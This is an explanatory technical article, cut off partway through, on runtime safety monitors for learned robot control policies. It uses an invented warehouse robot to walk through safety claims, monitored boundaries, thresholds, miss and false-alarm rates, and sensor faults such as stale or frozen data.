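# Runtime monitors for learned policies in physical systems: signals, thresholds, responses and missed detections

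## Learned policies, safety claims and what a runtime monitor does

A learned policy is a trained model that turns sensor readings into the movements of a robot, a vehicle or an aircraft. It acquires its behaviour from recorded examples or from practice, not from written rules. A runtime monitor is a component that checks, while the policy is in control, whether a condition needed for safety still holds. If the condition fails, the monitor triggers a response, such as braking.

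Many recent learned policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) traces the boom to July 2023, when Google announced RT-2, a language model with image input trained to generate robot actions directly. VLAs are now used outside the laboratory. *Nomagic puts an AI brain into live warehouse robots* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company Nomagic runs one in live warehouses and credits it with halving the human interventions its robots cause. *Delivery robot startup Robot.com bets its next act on wheeled humanoids* (Popa, 2026) describes a wheeled machine that packs orders and loads boxes using AI from the company Physical Intelligence.

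From here on, the example is an invented robot of this kind. It has a wheeled base, one arm with a gripper, cameras on its body and wrist, and a laser scanner near the floor that measures the distance to whatever is around it. A VLA controls both the base and the arm. The robot carries plastic totes between shelves and packing tables at up to 1.5 metres per second, in aisles where people also walk and work.

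### One control cycle

Suppose a robot is instructed to put the blue tote on the cart at bay four. The cameras capture images and the joint sensors measure the arm's position. The VLA uses these inputs and the instruction to compute a proposed action, which consists of target positions for the arm and gripper and a target speed for the base. A low-level controller compares these targets with the robot's actual state and drives the motors to reduce the difference. As the robot moves, the scene changes and the sensors provide new readings.

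Real systems can be about this simple. *π0.5* (2025) describes a VLA on robots with a wheeled base, two arms and four cameras. The model sends new targets 50 times a second to proportional-derivative controllers, which push each joint harder the further it is from its target and damp its motion as it approaches. The designers added no trajectory planning or collision detection. The later model in *π0.7* (2026) also sends targets to a simple controller of this type, 50 times a second on most robots and 20 on one heavier pair of arms. Such controllers don't check whether a target is safe to move towards, so the motors will push towards it even if someone's leg is in the way.

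The policy also may not compute a fresh action at every step. In *Offload or Overload* (2026), a study of the computing load of mobile robots, π0.5 produced actions in chunks of 50, and the robot executed 20 of them before querying the model again. At 50 actions a second, 20 actions last 0.4 seconds. At full speed, the example robot travels 60 centimetres in that time using an old image.

A monitor can take its readings at several points in this cycle. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) classifies external detectors by whether they read the model's inputs, its internal activations, its outputs or a different sensor. On the warehouse robot, these would be the camera images, the numbers inside the VLA, the proposed actions and the laser scanner. The choice affects when the monitor gets new data. The scanner can supply new distances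 while the robot is still working through a chunk, whereas the VLA's internal values change only when the model runs.

The monitor can keep a task from starting, block or alter a proposed action before it reaches the low-level controller, or act at the motors to cut the speed or apply the brakes, whatever the command. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety for robots with learned control, builds on the same division of roles, in which the model proposes actions and the deployed system around it determines which to permit.

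### Why testing before deployment is not enough

Testers can compare the behaviour of conventional software with a written specification, but a learned policy has none. Ferreira and colleagues note that the operating limits of a model that learns from examples are hard to determine, and that nobody can validate it over its complete operational design domain (ODD), the operating conditions for which engineers designed the system. Even an ODD as narrow as "indoors, dry floor, adults on foot" covers more camera images than anyone could test. Testers also cannot simply list safe commands, because the same command can have different consequences in different states, as when lowering a robot arm is harmless over an empty table but dangerous over a hand.

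Conditions also change after the tests, sometimes in the middle of a task. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of mid-task changes on fourteen current policies in simulation, with 8,000 pairs of attempts for each. Both attempts in a pair began with the same actions. Then, in one of them, the target moved, the camera shifted, an obstacle appeared or some other feature of the scene changed. Every policy succeeded less often after the change, by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. MolmoAct2, which did best, dropped from 80.3% to 66.9%. It failed 1,336 tasks that it completed without the change, partly offset by 264 that it completed only with the change. Querying the policies more or less often did not remove the gap at any setting tested. These failures in simulation are little evidence of how often anyone would get hurt, but similar changes are ordinary in a warehouse,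 where people move carts and pallets all day.

A policy's own confidence would help a runtime monitor if it dropped before a failure. Ideally, according to *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), a policy should succeed on 80% of the attempts for which it reports 80% confidence. Godwin's *CalVLA* (2026) tested a weaker property, whether confidence ranks failures below successes. The test used OpenVLA, an older open model that outputs seven action values at a time, each with a probability. Across 100 simulated test set-ups, Godwin used the lowest of the seven probabilities as the confidence score and computed its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets lower confidence than a randomly chosen success. The AUROC was 0.4485, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

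A high score means that the model concentrates its probability on one action, and imitating demonstrations does not explicitly teach a model whether its behaviour will succeed. The result covers one model on one benchmark, and Godwin raised the figure to about 0.73 with further training on successes and failures, so it does not rule out confidence as a warning sign. Even perfectly calibrated confidence in task success would miss some unsafe behaviour. The robot can put the tote on the right cart and clip somebody's elbow on the way, which *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* classes as "unsafe success".

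Tests are still useful. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats design, testing and verification as complementary evidence, none of which can guarantee that a system will encounter only the behaviours its developers anticipated. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) similarly distinguishes methods that verify a policy before execution from monitors that keep checking it during execution.

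### A worker and a simpler checker

Engineers had to deal with unverifiable components long before VLAs, and one of their solutions was to have a simpler component check the complex one. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates this with a fast sorting program that is too complicated to verify. A small verified program checks that the fast one only rearranged the items and that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, a slow, verified program sorts the list instead. Sha's real-world case is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the older, well-understood control laws of the Boeing 747. The aircraft should stay within the range of states that the secondary controller can stabilise. In control, this pattern is known as the Simplex architecture, and *Run Time Assurance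 for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) lists its parts: an unverified primary controller, a monitor, a verified backup controller and a switch between the two. The monitor only has to establish that a command leaves the system in a recoverable state, not that the command is the right one. For the warehouse robot, a recoverable state is one from which it can still stop. Unlike the sorting check, which is exact, a robot's check depends on sensor readings, which is one reason its reliability is hard to establish.

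### From a safety claim to an alarm

A safety claim is a statement, backed by evidence, that a given system is acceptably safe under stated conditions. For the example robot, it might cover one software version, one gripper, loads of up to ten kilograms, and the dry floor of one hall with trained staff in it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* calls for such narrow claims because tests with one gripper or payload do not support a claim about another.

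A boundary is a condition that must hold for the claim to hold. One boundary for the robot is that it must always be able to stop before it reaches a person. To monitor this, engineers need a signal, which is a quantity the monitor computes to judge whether the boundary holds. Ferreira and colleagues describe a nearly identical case, in which a mobile platform's monitor compares the braking distance with the distance to any obstacle a laser senses. The signal here can be the measured distance minus the stopping distance. The threshold is the signal value at which the monitor raises an alarm. If the robot needs one metre to stop and the threshold is 0.3 metres, the monitor raises the alarm when anything is closer than 1.3 metres. The response is what the system does next, which in this case is braking to a standstill. A full specification has other fields too, such as a deadline for the response.

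This signal is crude because the scanner registers a pallet and a person in the same way, so the robot brakes for both. A camera with a learned person detector could tell them apart, but the detector would be another learned component that can fail.

*Progress Probes P²* (2026) defines the same parts in a general form for monitors of VLAs. The signal *s* is a single number, computed from everything observed up to time *t*, that measures how far the attempt departs from successful ones. The detection time is the first *t* at which *s* exceeds a threshold δ, or infinity if it never does. (The distance signal fits this form if the signs of the signal and its threshold are reversed.) Defining the alarm by its time is useful because an alarm after a collision is too late to prevent it.

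### Counting misses and false alarms

A miss, or false negative, is a boundary crossing or failure without a timely alarm. A false alarm, or false positive, is an alarm when nothing is wrong. Counting either requires a definition of "hazardous" that does not depend on the monitor's output. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) count an intervention as correct if carrying on with the proposed action would violate a safety condition that the assessors fixed beforehand.

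Suppose the robot makes 1,000 trips down a shared aisle, and reviewers later conclude that on 40 of them, without intervention, it would have come too close to a person to stop in time.

| | Alarm in time | No alarm in time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous trips | 36 (correct alarms) | 4 (misses) | 40 |
| Harmless trips | 48 (false alarms) | 912 (correct silence) | 960 |
| Total | 84 | 916 | 1,000 |

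The miss rate is the share of hazardous cases that the monitor fails to detect in time, here 4 out of 40, or 10%. Detection coverage is the share it does detect in time, 90%. The false alarm rate is 48 out of 960, or 5%, but more than half of the 84 alarms were needless because harmless trips are so much more common than hazardous ones. Overall accuracy is a poor guide for the same reason, as Ferreira and colleagues warn. This monitor is right on 94.8% of trips, while one that never raised an alarm would be right on 96%.

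Mitigation coverage is the share of hazardous cases in which the alarm and the response together prevent the harm. Suppose braking prevented harm on 30 of the 36 trips with a correct alarm. On the other six, the loaded robot took longer to stop than the engineers had assumed, or the tote slid out of the gripper onto someone's foot. Mitigation coverage is then 30 out of 40, or 75%, compared with 90% for detection coverage. If a person stepped aside on one of the four missed trips, it still counts as a miss. Most studies of monitors for learned perception do not investigate what the system does after the alarm, according to Ferreira and colleagues, so a published figure is usually closer to detection coverage.

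In a table of a monitor's decisions and their outcomes, the entries for braking are less certain than those for continuing. Reviewers can see what happened when the robot continued, but when it braked, they have to reconstruct what would have happened if it had continued. Salako and Muhammad point out that a safe outcome after braking does not show that braking was necessary.

Rates also depend on what counts as one case. Salako and Muhammad count each decision of the checker, while *Progress Probes P²* counts each rollout, meaning one recorded attempt at a task from start to finish. A low rate per decision can still mean frequent false alarms. A monitor that decides 50 times a second and gives a false alarm on one decision in a thousand gives one every 20 seconds on average.

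### What the two errors cost

If each false alarm stops the robot for half a minute, the 48 in the table add 24 minutes over 1,000 trips. The four misses may do no harm, or one may break someone's ankle. That difference is a good reason to set a cautious threshold on a slow robot with a stable load.

Stopping has drawbacks, however. In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026), an alarm on a VLA-controlled arm sets the motion command to zero and locks the joint brakes. This protects the surroundings but abandons the task. Stopping can also be dangerous. A balancing robot may fall over, and a robot holding a tote high may throw the load if it stops hard. *Certified Control* (2021), which proposes a checking architecture for self-driving cars, acknowledges that its monitor will sometimes intervene against a safe action, and that this is a bigger problem when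 the intervention is itself risky. Emergency braking that delays the warehouse robot by half a minute can cause a rear-end collision on a motorway.

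## From a safety claim to a list of monitored boundaries

No sensor can measure whether the warehouse robot is "acceptably safe", so engineers have to find the conditions its safety claim depends on and, for each one, write a monitor specification that the robot can check while it works.

Developers usually set out the support for a claim in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a tree. The main claim is at the top, smaller claims support it, and evidence such as test reports supports the smallest ones. For the robot, the top claim might be that it moves totes around the hall without injuring anyone. One claim below it is that the robot can always stop before it reaches a person. That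 claim depends on others about the scanner, the brakes and the floor.

### Finding the conditions

In *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023) propose asking, before deployment, what could happen in operation to make each element of this tree false. They call each such possibility a challenge claim, and they call the observations that would support it counter-evidence. For each piece of counter-evidence, engineers define what to monitor, the criterion for judging it and the value that triggers action.

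Suppose the safety case claims that the robot stops within one metre, based on braking tests with a ten-kilogram load on dry concrete. The claim may become false if someone loads fifteen kilograms, the floor gets wet, the brakes wear or the laser scans reach the controller late. The corresponding candidates for monitoring are the load's weight, wheel slip, a trend towards longer stops and the age of the scans' timestamps.

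Not every item on the list needs a fast reaction. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's example, the object detector of a self-driving car, produces nine items. One is a lidar (laser sensor) that stops supplying data, which needs an immediate response. Others are less urgent, such as an unapproved software version, a camera that nobody has calibrated for six months, and a rising number of missed pedestrians per 1,000 miles across the fleet.

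This method can only challenge what the safety case contains. A hazard analysis starts from the possible harm instead, so it can find conditions that the safety case omits. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) applies one such analysis, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, to an Amazon warehouse robot that moves among people at up to 2 metres per second. The analysis begins with losses, such as an injured worker, and works back to the hazards that lead to them and the constraints that would prevent those hazards. It then looks for commands that would break a constraint if issued too late, too early, for too long or not at all, and for the causes of each.

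Some of the causes involve no broken part. In one scenario, staff wear yellow vests that were missing from the training data. In another, fifteen people and eight other robots crowd the scene, and the total delay reaches 116 milliseconds although every component stays within its specification. Both scenarios come from a framework still in development, and its numbers are design targets, not field results.

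A claim can also be too vague to break down. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* calls for a boundary description that covers the robot's configuration, tools and payloads, the workspace, the permitted kinds of contact, how close people may come, communications, task types and supervision. "Indoor operation" leaves nearly all of this open. Even a specific condition may lack a clear boundary. In *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) describe a farm robot that can work safely in rain but not in snow, and has no clear way to tell when sleet has become snow. They divide the top claim into safety inside the defined operating context and safety outside it, because a robot will sometimes leave that context before it recognises that it has done so.

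### Writing one specification

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, published in July 2026, proposes five fields for each monitored condition:

- the assumption or constraint
- the signal and its update rate
- the threshold or other decision rule
- the required response and its deadline
- the authority that confirms or resolves the event

A sixth field is worth adding for test evidence, meaning the trials that show the signal, rule and response working together on this particular robot.

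The update rate limits how soon the monitor can detect anything. A scanner that completes 30 scans a second leaves 33 milliseconds between scans, and the example robot travels five centimetres in that time at full speed. The decision rule has to raise the alarm before the robot crosses the boundary. In an example from *Specifying Safety Monitors for Autonomous Systems*, a robot must never exceed 3 metres per second, so the monitor applies the emergency brake at 2 metres per second.

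A deadline should cover slow cases as well as typical ones. Once a person is detected inside the braking distance, Negri requires a stop command within 100 milliseconds in 95% of cases and within 150 milliseconds in all cases. The example robot travels another 7.5 centimetres in the extra 50 milliseconds.

No person can approve a response that quickly. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues report that a driver who takes over an automated car can need around 35 seconds to stabilise its steering. The response to a fast hazard therefore has to be automatic, and the authority field records who decides afterwards whether the robot may resume.

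The monitor can also fail, for instance by using stale data or losing its connection, and *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* requires engineers to specify what happens then. If the distance monitor on the example robot stops reporting, the base should brake as though an alarm had sounded.

For the test evidence, Negri pairs each requirement with a validation method. Engineers would check the stop command with hardware-in-the-loop testing, which connects the real controller to a simulated machine. They would check the response to degraded sensing by deliberately causing the fault, a method called fault injection.

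### Six boundaries for the warehouse robot

The table applies these fields to the example robot. All its numbers are illustrative.

| Boundary (assumption) | Signal and update rate | Decision rule | Response and deadline | Authority | Test evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to people: the robot can stop before it reaches anyone | Scanner distance minus stopping distance, 30 times a second | Below 0.3 m | Brake command within 100 ms | Automatic stop; shift lead reviews repeated stops | Braking trials at full load with leg-shaped targets |
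| Contact force: the arm never presses hard enough to injure | Force at the wrist and joints, 1,000 times a second | Above 50 N | Arm stops pushing and yields within 10 ms | Automatic; trained worker checks the person and releases the arm | Arm pressed against a force gauge in many poses |
| Lighting: the hall is as bright as it was in the tests | Light sensor beside the cameras, once a second | Outside 300–2,000 lux; alarm holds for at least 30 s | Slow to 0.3 m/s within 2 s, put the tote down, wait | Shift lead | Trials with lamps dimmed and brightened mid-task |
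| Age of sensor data: decisions use recent readings | Current time minus timestamp, 50 times a second | Scan older than 100 ms or image older than 600 ms | Brake command within 100 ms | Automatic; technician after three events in an hour | Injected delays, frozen images and lost messages |
| Permitted zone: the base stays in its assigned aisles | Distance to the zone edge on the map minus stopping distance, 20 times a second | Below 0.3 m | Brake command within 100 ms, then a new route | Fleet operator | Runs at the edge with position errors added |
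| Trained tasks: the policy attempts only tasks that it passed in tests | Request compared with a list of tested actions and objects, once per request | No match | Refuse before any movement | Worker rewords the request; engineer approves new tasks after testing | Reworded, impossible, hazardous and untested requests |

Negri's constraints reduce the robot's speed in steps, which is a less crude way to protect people than a single braking threshold. The limit is 1.0 metre per second within two metres of a person and 0.5 within one metre, so the stopping distance also shortens as the robot approaches. The contact-force monitor covers cases where the distance monitor has failed or where contact is part of the job, as when the robot hands over a tote. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends keeping force protection independent of the model that performs the task, so that the model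 cannot override it.

Poor lighting calls for a milder response than a person in the robot's path. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) points out that a system outside its intended operating conditions may perform worse without creating a safety problem. The 30-second hold keeps the robot from switching repeatedly between modes when a cloud passes over a skylight.

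Light level may also be the wrong quantity to measure. Dario and colleagues note that operating limits set for the whole system do not always match the range of data that a model handles well. In one of Negri's scenarios, for example, the colour temperature of a warehouse's lamps shifts from 4,000 to 5,500 kelvin, and over three months the perception system's accuracy falls from 98.2% to 91.7%. If the new lamps were as bright as the old ones, a light meter would not detect the change. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy propose measuring light levels, colours and surfaces in the camera images, which would be more likely to detect it.

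The two limits on data age differ because the robot uses the data differently. A policy that executes 0.4 seconds of actions from one image will routinely act on images at least that old, so a limit of 100 milliseconds would raise alarms constantly. The braking rule uses the scanner, and if a scan is delayed by 100 milliseconds, the robot is 15 centimetres closer to an obstacle than the monitor calculates.

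The zone monitor depends on the robot's estimate of its own position. In another of Negri's scenarios, someone moves a stack of pallets and the estimate drifts by more than 0.2 metres. The 0.3-metre margin absorbs an error of that size, but a larger error could let the robot cross the line while the signal still looks safe. A later section covers permissions, which determine whether a particular robot may enter a zone at all.

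The case for checking tasks is strong. In *OGAM*, Darwish, Yin and colleagues (2026) recombined the actions and objects of a simulated kitchen into new instructions and gave them to four VLAs. None of the four completed any of the 24 feasible instructions. On 17 of them, OpenVLA instead completed a task from its training. Darwish and colleagues screen requests with a language model that converts each one into a fixed form, such as move(wine, wine-rack), and rejects those that are unsafe or impossible in the current scene. Screening does not help when the policy performs the wrong task after a valid request, so the policy's behaviour also needs a monitor.

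### Indicators that need a whole fleet

Some claims are about rates and cannot be checked from a single robot's current state. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires safety performance indicators for such claims. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) defines an indicator as a metric, calculated from measurements, and a threshold. Comparing the two determines whether a particular claim in the safety case still has support. If the metric crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the developers have to revise the case or the system.

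A measurement is a safety indicator only if it has a threshold and is tied to a safety claim. For example, a camera's 1% miss rate becomes an indicator only once engineers have worked out how many missed objects the vehicle can tolerate, given its other sensors. Smooth cornering is good for passengers, but it is an ordinary performance measure unless a safety claim depends on it.

Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, add the amount of exposure over which incidents are counted. In their example, an autonomously taxiing aircraft may leave the side of the runway at most once in a million taxi operations. An illustrative fleet of 40 warehouse robots, each making 200 trips a day, would need 125 days to complete a million trips. A single incident proves little because it may be the one the target allows, so engineers have to look at the whole fleet's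 history to see whether such incidents are becoming too frequent.

A monitor and an indicator therefore lead to different actions. A monitor must brake the robot within a fraction of a second when someone steps in front of it, whereas staff have 24 hours to investigate when an indicator in Negri's framework worsens by more than 5%. *From Uncertainty Representation to Safety Performance Monitoring for Operational Safety Assurance* (Laxman, Jiby and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction between safety monitoring, which adapts the vehicle to immediate risk, and safety performance monitoring, which evaluates safety measures over the long term. It assigns indicators to claims that developers cannot settle before deployment because they lack operational data.

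An indicator can also track how well a monitor works. In Denney and Pai's safety case, the barriers against a runway overrun include runtime monitoring and a switch away from the learned perception system when it is unreliable. One indicator counts how often the system fails to make that switch. For the warehouse robot, the equivalent would be the number of times per 10,000 trips that the distance monitor should have triggered the brakes but did not.

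Operators should learn that a safety claim is false before anyone is injured. According to Ratiu and colleagues, UL 4600 therefore requires more than counts of past losses. It also requires leading indicators, such as unexpected activations of a fail-safe, that can give warning before serious harm. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy similarly set their trigger for missed pedestrians at a rate 10% above the one measured in tests. In their example, this rate still satisfies the safety requirement, which leaves time to investigate. If the investigation finds a real problem, the operator can reduce speeds, keep the vehicles out of certain areas or ground the fleet.

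Good readings are weaker evidence than bad ones because, as Ratiu and colleagues stress, a claim can be false while its indicator remains within the threshold. They propose checking whether losses occur without any violation of a lower-level indicator, which would show that the set of indicators gives too little warning. An accident-free record can also mislead. Denney and Pai describe practical drift, in which operators relax one safety margin to work faster, see no accident, and relax another. The warehouse might shorten the pause after each stop and then widen the lighting limits, with each change looking harmless until several margins are gone.

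### When a boundary cannot be monitored

A boundary can be monitored if some available measurement changes when its condition fails, the alarm leaves enough time for the response, and the measurement can distinguish harm from acceptable behaviour. Many conditions in a safety case do not meet all three requirements.

The robot's claim assumes a dry floor, but nothing on the robot measures moisture. Engineers can sometimes use a proxy, a measurable quantity that changes with the one they care about. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues describe a car whose safety claim limits the intensity of rain. The car has no instrument designed to check that limit, so it uses the rain sensor that controls its windscreen wipers and treats the switch to rapid wiping as the boundary. This is acceptable because rapid wiping starts before the rain reaches the limit. Wheel slip is a worse proxy for a wet floor,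 because the wheels may not slip until the robot brakes, which is when it needs grip.

Other monitors are unsuitable because they respond too slowly. Darwish and colleagues' monitor stops a policy when its visual attention departs from the pattern of successful attempts. In simulation it stopped 87–100% of failed attempts and wrongly stopped 3–5% of successful ones. But it ignores the first two seconds and then requires three seconds of sustained deviation, so it cannot raise an alarm in the first five seconds. The warehouse robot can travel 7.5 metres in that time, which makes the monitor useless for preventing a collision, though it can still end a hopeless task.

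Even an instant alarm can be too late. Suppose the robot takes 0.15 seconds to react and then slows by 1.5 metres per second every second. From full speed, it needs about 0.98 metres to stop. If someone steps out from behind a rack 0.8 metres ahead, a monitor that triggers only when the person appears cannot prevent a collision by braking alone.

In other cases the sensors may work perfectly and still not show whether a boundary has been crossed. A worker who guides the gripper during a handover and one who is trying to push it away can produce the same force reading. When the robot removes a tote from someone's table, the motion is identical whether or not that person agreed. A better camera or force sensor does not measure intent or consent. The system would need separate information, such as a recorded request or a button that the worker presses to accept a handover, and even this shows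 only what the person communicated.

### What to do instead

The warehouse could narrow its claim, promising safety only for shifts that begin with a floor inspection and only in aisles without a water supply. Engineers can also make the operating limits stricter than the real ones to allow for slow or noisy sensing. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues give the example of a drone that can fly in winds below 15 kilometres an hour with gusts of up to 20, but follows a simple limit of 12. As a result, the drone stays on the ground on some days when it could have flown safely.

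Adding a sensor allows a wider safety claim. For an office robot whose object detector may miss translucent walls, the same guidance suggests a second sensor of a different type. The new sensor needs its own specification and tests. If it shares a clock, power supply or processor with the old one, a single fault can disable both.

Restricting the task can remove the need for a fast alarm. With the braking figures above, a robot that passes blind corners at 0.5 metres per second stops in about 0.16 metres, well short of someone who appears 0.8 metres ahead. Banning direct handovers and having workers collect totes from a table would similarly remove most cases in which the robot has to distinguish a welcome touch from an unwelcome one.

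Some risk will remain, and the safety case should state it. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues want developers to document and communicate the basis for accepting that risk, because the people who decide whether a risk is acceptable are often not the people who bear it. Automotive engineers, for example, make that decision for an autonomous car's passengers and for other road users. For the warehouse, the entry might read: "An unreported spill can lengthen the stopping distance, and the robot cannot detect one before it brakes. The site manager accepted this risk after consulting the aisle staff, and will review it if the fleet logs more than two slips in 10,000 stops."

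## Signals from sensors, inputs and operating conditions

A monitor can compute many useful signals, such as the warehouse robot's laser distance, wrist force and image age, without access to the VLA's internal values or proposed actions. These signals are only as reliable as the sensors that produce them, so engineers need to know what each sensor cannot detect and how its readings can be wrong.

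### What each sensor measures and misses

A laser scanner, or lidar, emits light and calculates distances from the reflections. Many inexpensive scanners cover only one horizontal slice. Chandra, Thareja and George (2026), in *AVD*, describe a prototype remotely driven wheelchair with such a scanner and warn that the scanner cannot detect a drop below the slice or an overhang above it. The example robot's scanner is near the floor, so it would detect the legs of a packing table but not the tabletop that the arm might hit. According to *GlassGuard* (2026), a scanner can also miss a glass door or report points where nothing exists, because glass may let laser light through, reflect it away or return very little of it.

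Chandra and colleagues also recorded 2,025 scans in clear and dirty conditions and measured the share of forward measurements that returned a valid distance. Compared with clear air, the share was 4% lower in water mist, 7% lower in dust and 23% lower with a thin film over the scanner. These figures do not show how often the scanner would miss an obstacle. Nearby walls and furniture produced enough returns to trigger the obstacle test in every scan, including all 147 with no target in front of the scanner.

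Cameras record colour and brightness, but a single ordinary camera does not measure distance directly. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) lists many causes of image degradation, including glare, fog, condensation, cracked lenses, dead pixels and errors in the camera's software. Depth cameras measure distance, but reflective surfaces can corrupt their readings. *Reliability-Guided RGB-D Sensor Fusion for Glare-Resilient Navigation Costmaps* (2026) reports that, in reflective scenes, a robot collided in 14 of 98 trials when it used an ordinary depth map and in 1 of 105 when its software accounted for the reliability of the depth readings.

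Force and torque sensors on a robot arm give no warning before contact. A force/torque sensor at the wrist measures how hard the gripper pushes and twists, but it cannot register a collision at the elbow. Torque sensors in the joints respond to contact along more of the arm, but software first has to subtract the torque that the arm's own weight and movement produce.

Some robots estimate torque from the motor current instead. In a bench test in *Contact Sensing via Joint Torque Sensors and a Force/Torque Sensor* (2025), the typical error was 0.16 newton metres with this method and 0.03 with a torque sensor. Kim, Ham and Kim (2026), in *Compact Optical Single-axis Joint Torque Sensor Using Redundant Photo-Reflectors and Quadratic-Programming Calibration*, explain that gearbox friction makes current-based estimates poor at low torque, especially when the joint is almost still. An error then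 could be dangerous if the arm is slowly pressing on someone's hand. Torque sensors can also be wrong, because heat from the motor and electronics can shift their zero point. If the wrist sensor on the warehouse robot drifts by 10 newtons, it may read 40 newtons when the real force is 50, and the alarm set at 50 newtons will not sound.

Joint encoders measure joint angles but provide no information about the surroundings, and their readings can be wrong. The test robot in *AI Space Cortex* (2025) can simulate a fault in which a joint moves while its reported position stays the same. The arm may then fail to touch a surface it should have reached. A monitor that compares commanded and reported positions would find no error, so detecting this fault requires a camera or a contact sensor.

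### Checking the health of a sensor

Sensor-health signals indicate whether readings are recent and plausible. The simplest is a reading's age, which is only as accurate as its timestamp. The timestamp should record when the sensor took the measurement, and *Zephyron* (2026), a design for a mobile robot, points out that the time an image becomes available to software may differ from the time of exposure. If the camera and the monitor run on different computers, any offset between their clocks also adds error to the calculated age.

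An age check needs to be combined with other checks, including checks for invalid values and future timestamps. In *AgriSense* (2026), which simulates a greenhouse robot, a readiness check required every input to be present, no more than two seconds old and time-stamped within a second of the others. It rejected all 52 sets of inputs made to break these rules. But it accepted all 64 sets that contained extreme or non-finite values, such as infinity, and one with a future timestamp, which gave it a negative age and so put it under the two-second limit.

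A reading can also have a new timestamp but old contents. *A Practical Proprioceptive Data Collection Utility for the Unitree GO1* (2026) reports that 90.3% of the rows in a four-legged robot's logs were identical to the row before, because the logger wrote rows much faster than new states arrived. Comparing all 73 sensor values from row to row revealed the repeats and two stalls of 10.5 and 49.4 seconds. A few repeats are normal in such a system, but real measurements contain noise and rarely stay exactly the same for long, so the useful signal is the time since the values last changed.

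Frozen camera images are particularly hard to detect from a robot's movements. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) gave two VLAs either a black image or a repeated old one. In simulation, for the first 20 steps after the wrist image froze, the robot moved in almost the same direction as it would have with a working camera. By steps 50 to 79, the two directions were nearly unrelated. When the wrist camera of π0.5 failed at the start of a task, sustained contact forces exceeded 100 newtons in 36% of attempts with a frozen image and in none with a black image. Small trials on a real arm confirmed that wrist-camera faults severely reduce task success, but did not consistently reproduce the more extreme joint positions seen in simulation. A monitor that checks only for unusual movements would miss the fault during the first 20 steps, so it is better to check for freezing at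 the camera.

Old data are sometimes harmless. In *Alpha* (2026), a simulated robot grasped a block in all 15 attempts using observations half a second old. The block had moved 2.5 centimetres, which was within the gripper's tolerance of about 3.5 centimetres. The warehouse robot's base can travel 75 centimetres in half a second, so engineers should set the age limit for data according to how far things can move before an error matters.

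Comparing two sensors can expose faults that neither reveals alone. If the wheel encoders measure 20 centimetres of travel while every laser distance stays the same, either the scan has frozen or the wheels are spinning on the spot, but the comparison does not show which. Two working sensors can also disagree, for example when a camera shows a glass door that the laser passes through. The cautious choice is then to assume the door is there. Possenti and colleagues note that software that combines sensor readings can compensate for a degraded sensor without identifying it, which is a good reason to compare the readings before combining them.

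Some faults have no clear signature. Smoke can reduce the number of lidar returns, but so can a tunnel's shape, the surface of its walls or the robot's motion. *When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over* (2026) therefore estimates the lidar's reliability from several cues and switches to radar-based positioning when the estimate falls too low.

### Why missing data must not count as safe

A laser scanner may receive no reflection because the path is clear or because a dark or transparent object is blocking it. If the software records every missing return as the scanner's maximum range, a blocked or broken scanner produces the largest possible distance, so the robot's safety signal is at its safest value when the sensor has failed completely.

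Live systems commonly fill gaps in sensor data with the last valid reading, according to *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026), but this is dangerous in a physical system. If a robot's last valid scan showed a person four metres away, the signal will still show four metres as the robot drives into them. According to the same paper, marking missing values would not expose a stuck sensor, because it keeps supplying plausible numbers.

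A monitor needs a third state, "unknown", besides "safe" and "unsafe". If a boundary can't be checked without a given sensor, "unknown" has to trigger a response. *Zephyron* applies this rule to its image detector, whose failure must never be treated as a sign that the path is clear.

The monitor also needs its own clock, because code that runs only when data arrive cannot detect that they have stopped. *Maxwait* (2026) gives the example of an automatic braking system that should receive lidar and radar readings at known times and can detect a missing one within a fixed delay. On the wheelchair prototype, vibration loosened a wire and the motion sensor stopped sending data for 2.06 seconds while the lidar and cameras kept working. Chandra and colleagues had specified a limit of half a second for such gaps but had not yet built the monitor to enforce it.

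### Three classes of input monitor

A working sensor can still supply an input the model handles badly. Dario and colleagues divide the monitors for this problem into three classes and demonstrate them on a model that locates the runway in images taken from a landing aircraft.

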